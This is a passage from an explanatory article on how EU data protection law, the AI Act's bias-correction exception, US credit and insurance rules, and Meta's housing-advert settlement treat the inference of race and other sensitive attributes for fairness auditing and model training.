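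The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so many of the experiments described earlier would fall under ordinary data protection rules.

On 1 August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (Case C-184/20) that publishing data that can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation amounts to processing sensitive data, as the law firm Wiggin explains. Lithuania required certain people in public posts to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A declaration could disclose a person's sexual orientation by naming their partner. In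 *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, another law firm, Matheson, interprets the ruling as covering any personal data liable to reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly.

A pseudo-label for race or religion is an easier case, because its only purpose is to reveal the characteristic. Inaccuracy is unlikely to help the lender, since the court held in a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21) that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The 14,000 wrong guesses in the loan example would then count as well as the 86,000 right ones. How to treat a very weak guess, such as a soft label that barely differs from group 1's share of all applicants, is less clear.

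In 2025, the European Commission considered narrowing the definition of special-category data to data that reveal a characteristic directly. The change appeared in a leaked draft, but the Commission removed it from the published proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. The chair of the EU's data protection board was "quite relieved" by the removal, Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. The published proposal would still add an exception for developing and operating AI systems. Parliament was working on it in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The court's broad definition is therefore still the one to plan for.

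The AI Act provides an exception for correcting bias. It was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning organisations that develop such systems or have them developed. Credit scoring of individuals is on the high-risk list. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses this original version. In July 2026 the European Union replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and six conditions apply. The second column gives their likely consequences for a lender that infers race.

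| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for pseudo-labels |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The lender has to explain why a method without group labels isn't enough |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security | The marketing department can't have the guesses |
| Strict, documented access controls | Only authorised staff, bound by confidentiality, can see them |
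| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Sharing guesses with an outside auditor becomes difficult |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | A later audit may need new guesses |
| Records of why the processing was strictly necessary | The lender has to write down its reasons |

The first condition makes the comparison with DRO legally relevant. A lender that only wants to reduce errors for badly served applicants may not need to infer anyone's race, but one that wants to measure or close a parity gap has a stronger case for doing so, because methods that don't use group labels aren't designed to do either.

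The fourth condition conflicts with the idea of a trusted third party. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes a contractor that processes data on the company's behalf, but Article 4a refers to "other parties", which it doesn't define. It might be safer for an independent body to collect people's answers itself, with their explicit consent, and give the lender only the resulting gap. The lender would still have to send that body its decisions, but wouldn't have to send any inferred attributes.

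Article 4a covers both detecting and correcting bias, so EU law sets the same conditions for auditing with inferred attributes and training on them. The article requires deletion of the data but doesn't mention models trained on them. A lender that deletes its pseudo-labels but keeps the model that produced them might meet the deletion requirement and still be able to recreate the labels, although the limits on reuse and the GDPR would still apply.

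The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, and delay the main duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 in the case of credit scoring. Lenders needn't wait until then to work on bias. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes bias correction as a substantial public interest and says the exception should apply early so that providers can prepare.

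In January 2026, two EU data protection bodies recommended that the wider exception keep the strict necessity test, a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity test. In its *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026), the European Disability Forum objects that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. The Forum considers this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination.

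### United States credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the act, contains the limits mentioned earlier on asking about race and sex. Xin and colleagues explain that these limits made proxies a practical tool for checking lenders' decisions.

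Regulation B does allow a lender to ask applicants about sensitive attributes for a self-test, a study designed and used specifically to check whether the lender complies with the law. The lender must tell applicants that they don't have to answer. A survey of 200 applicants could qualify if the lender used the answers for an audit. Using the answers to train an estimator that influences future decisions is harder to fit into this definition.

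Regulators have also relied on estimates of race. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Department of Justice ordered Ally, a large car lender, to pay $80 million to consumers harmed by discriminatory pricing. Ally had let car dealers raise the interest rate on individual loans. It had no record of borrowers' race, so the agencies estimated race from names and addresses. Cases against Fifth Third Bank and the finance companies of Honda and Toyota followed in 2015 and 2016.

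The method was controversial. A 2014 study prepared for a lenders' trade association found that BISG overstated racial disparities, and Republican congressional staff titled a 2015 report on the cases "Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy". Xin and colleagues collect later evidence that the method can either overstate or understate disparities. They conclude that regulators and companies should treat proxy-based tests as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. This seems right when a case could cost a company $80 million, and it applies equally when a company uses the same tests to clear itself.

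Cases like Ally's depend on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. In April 2026 the CFPB removed this doctrine from Regulation B, where it was called the "effects test". In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency argues that ECOA lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes. Earlier regulators had based the test on congressional reports from the 1970s, one of which said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

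The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, although opponents had sued in May to overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI as the other plaintiffs. The plaintiffs include a provider of services for detecting and reducing bias in credit models (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the statute itself permits disparate-impact claims. According to a later Consumer Finance Monitor article (2026), they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are scheduled to continue until 12 January 2027. Lenders are subject to the revised regulation unless the court sets it aside.

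Disparate impact claims are still possible under other laws after the change. The CFPB acknowledges that the Supreme Court has recognised them under employment law and the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans. A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to look for unintended gaps. A credit card company has less reason under federal law, although ECOA still prohibits intentional discrimination and a large gap may prompt questions about intent.

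Regulation B prohibits a lender from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction, with limited exceptions. A lender could argue that a classifier trained with a fairness penalty based on guessed race complies, because it never receives anyone's race and treats applicants with identical features identically. An opponent could reply that the lender deliberately changed the weight of each feature because of its effect on a racial group. The law on this is unsettled. While the effects test applied, a lender could at least present the adjustment as a way to avoid liability for disparate impact. Under the revised regulation that justification is weaker, at least for loans that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover.

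Auditing is easier to defend because it doesn't alter decisions. But a lender that finds a gap has to decide how to respond. Its options range from removing a feature that has no good business reason to retraining on inferred race, which carries more legal risk.

### Insurance rules

Insurance regulators in some US states have moved towards more testing. Colorado's SB21-169, passed in 2021, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. A draft regulation from 2023 would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and compare approval rates. If the rates for White applicants and another group differed by a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points, insurers would have to run further tests to find the variables responsible. Xin and colleagues still described the regulation as a draft in 2026.

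A fixed threshold does not adjust for errors in inferred race. If an insurer's estimator had the error rates in the loan example, and those errors were unrelated to the insurer's decisions, a true gap of 6 points would appear as 4.3 and pass. Errors that depend on where people live could instead push a true gap of 4 points over the threshold. The insurer and its regulator would need a sample with self-reported race to know which is happening.

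New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, gives guidance on underwriting and pricing with AI or outside consumer data. Insurers should check whether their models have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If they do, insurers should look for a legitimate explanation, and then for a less discriminatory alternative. For these checks, they can use data they already have on protected-class membership or infer membership with accepted statistical methods. The letter doesn't require them to collect more data.

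Both frameworks concern inferring attributes for testing. Neither calls for insurers to train their models on the inferred attributes, though New York's search for alternatives is close to model selection.

### Proxies at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, has used guesses about race both to measure its systems and to change how they behave. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2021 Meta paper on measuring racial fairness with race predicted from ZIP codes and census data, and report that Twitter took a similar approach.

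Meta went further after the Department of Justice accused it of discrimination in the delivery of housing adverts. In a June 2022 settlement, it agreed to build a system, which it introduced in January 2023 as the Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen a housing advert, the system compares their makeup by sex and estimated race with that of everyone eligible to see it. If the two differ too much, the system changes how Meta bids to show the advert, which brings them closer together. It estimates race with BISG and adds random noise to the totals, so the part that adjusts delivery doesn't receive a race label for any individual.

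The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, the racial makeup of an advert's audience be within 10% of that of the eligible audience for 81% of the housing adverts it covered. For makeup by sex, the same limit had to be met for 91.7% of them. An outside reviewer checked compliance. Because race was estimated, meeting the racial target showed that the gap in estimated race was small, but the gap in actual race remained unknown.

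The agreement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, the agreement no longer requires Meta to run the system or let a reviewer check the results.
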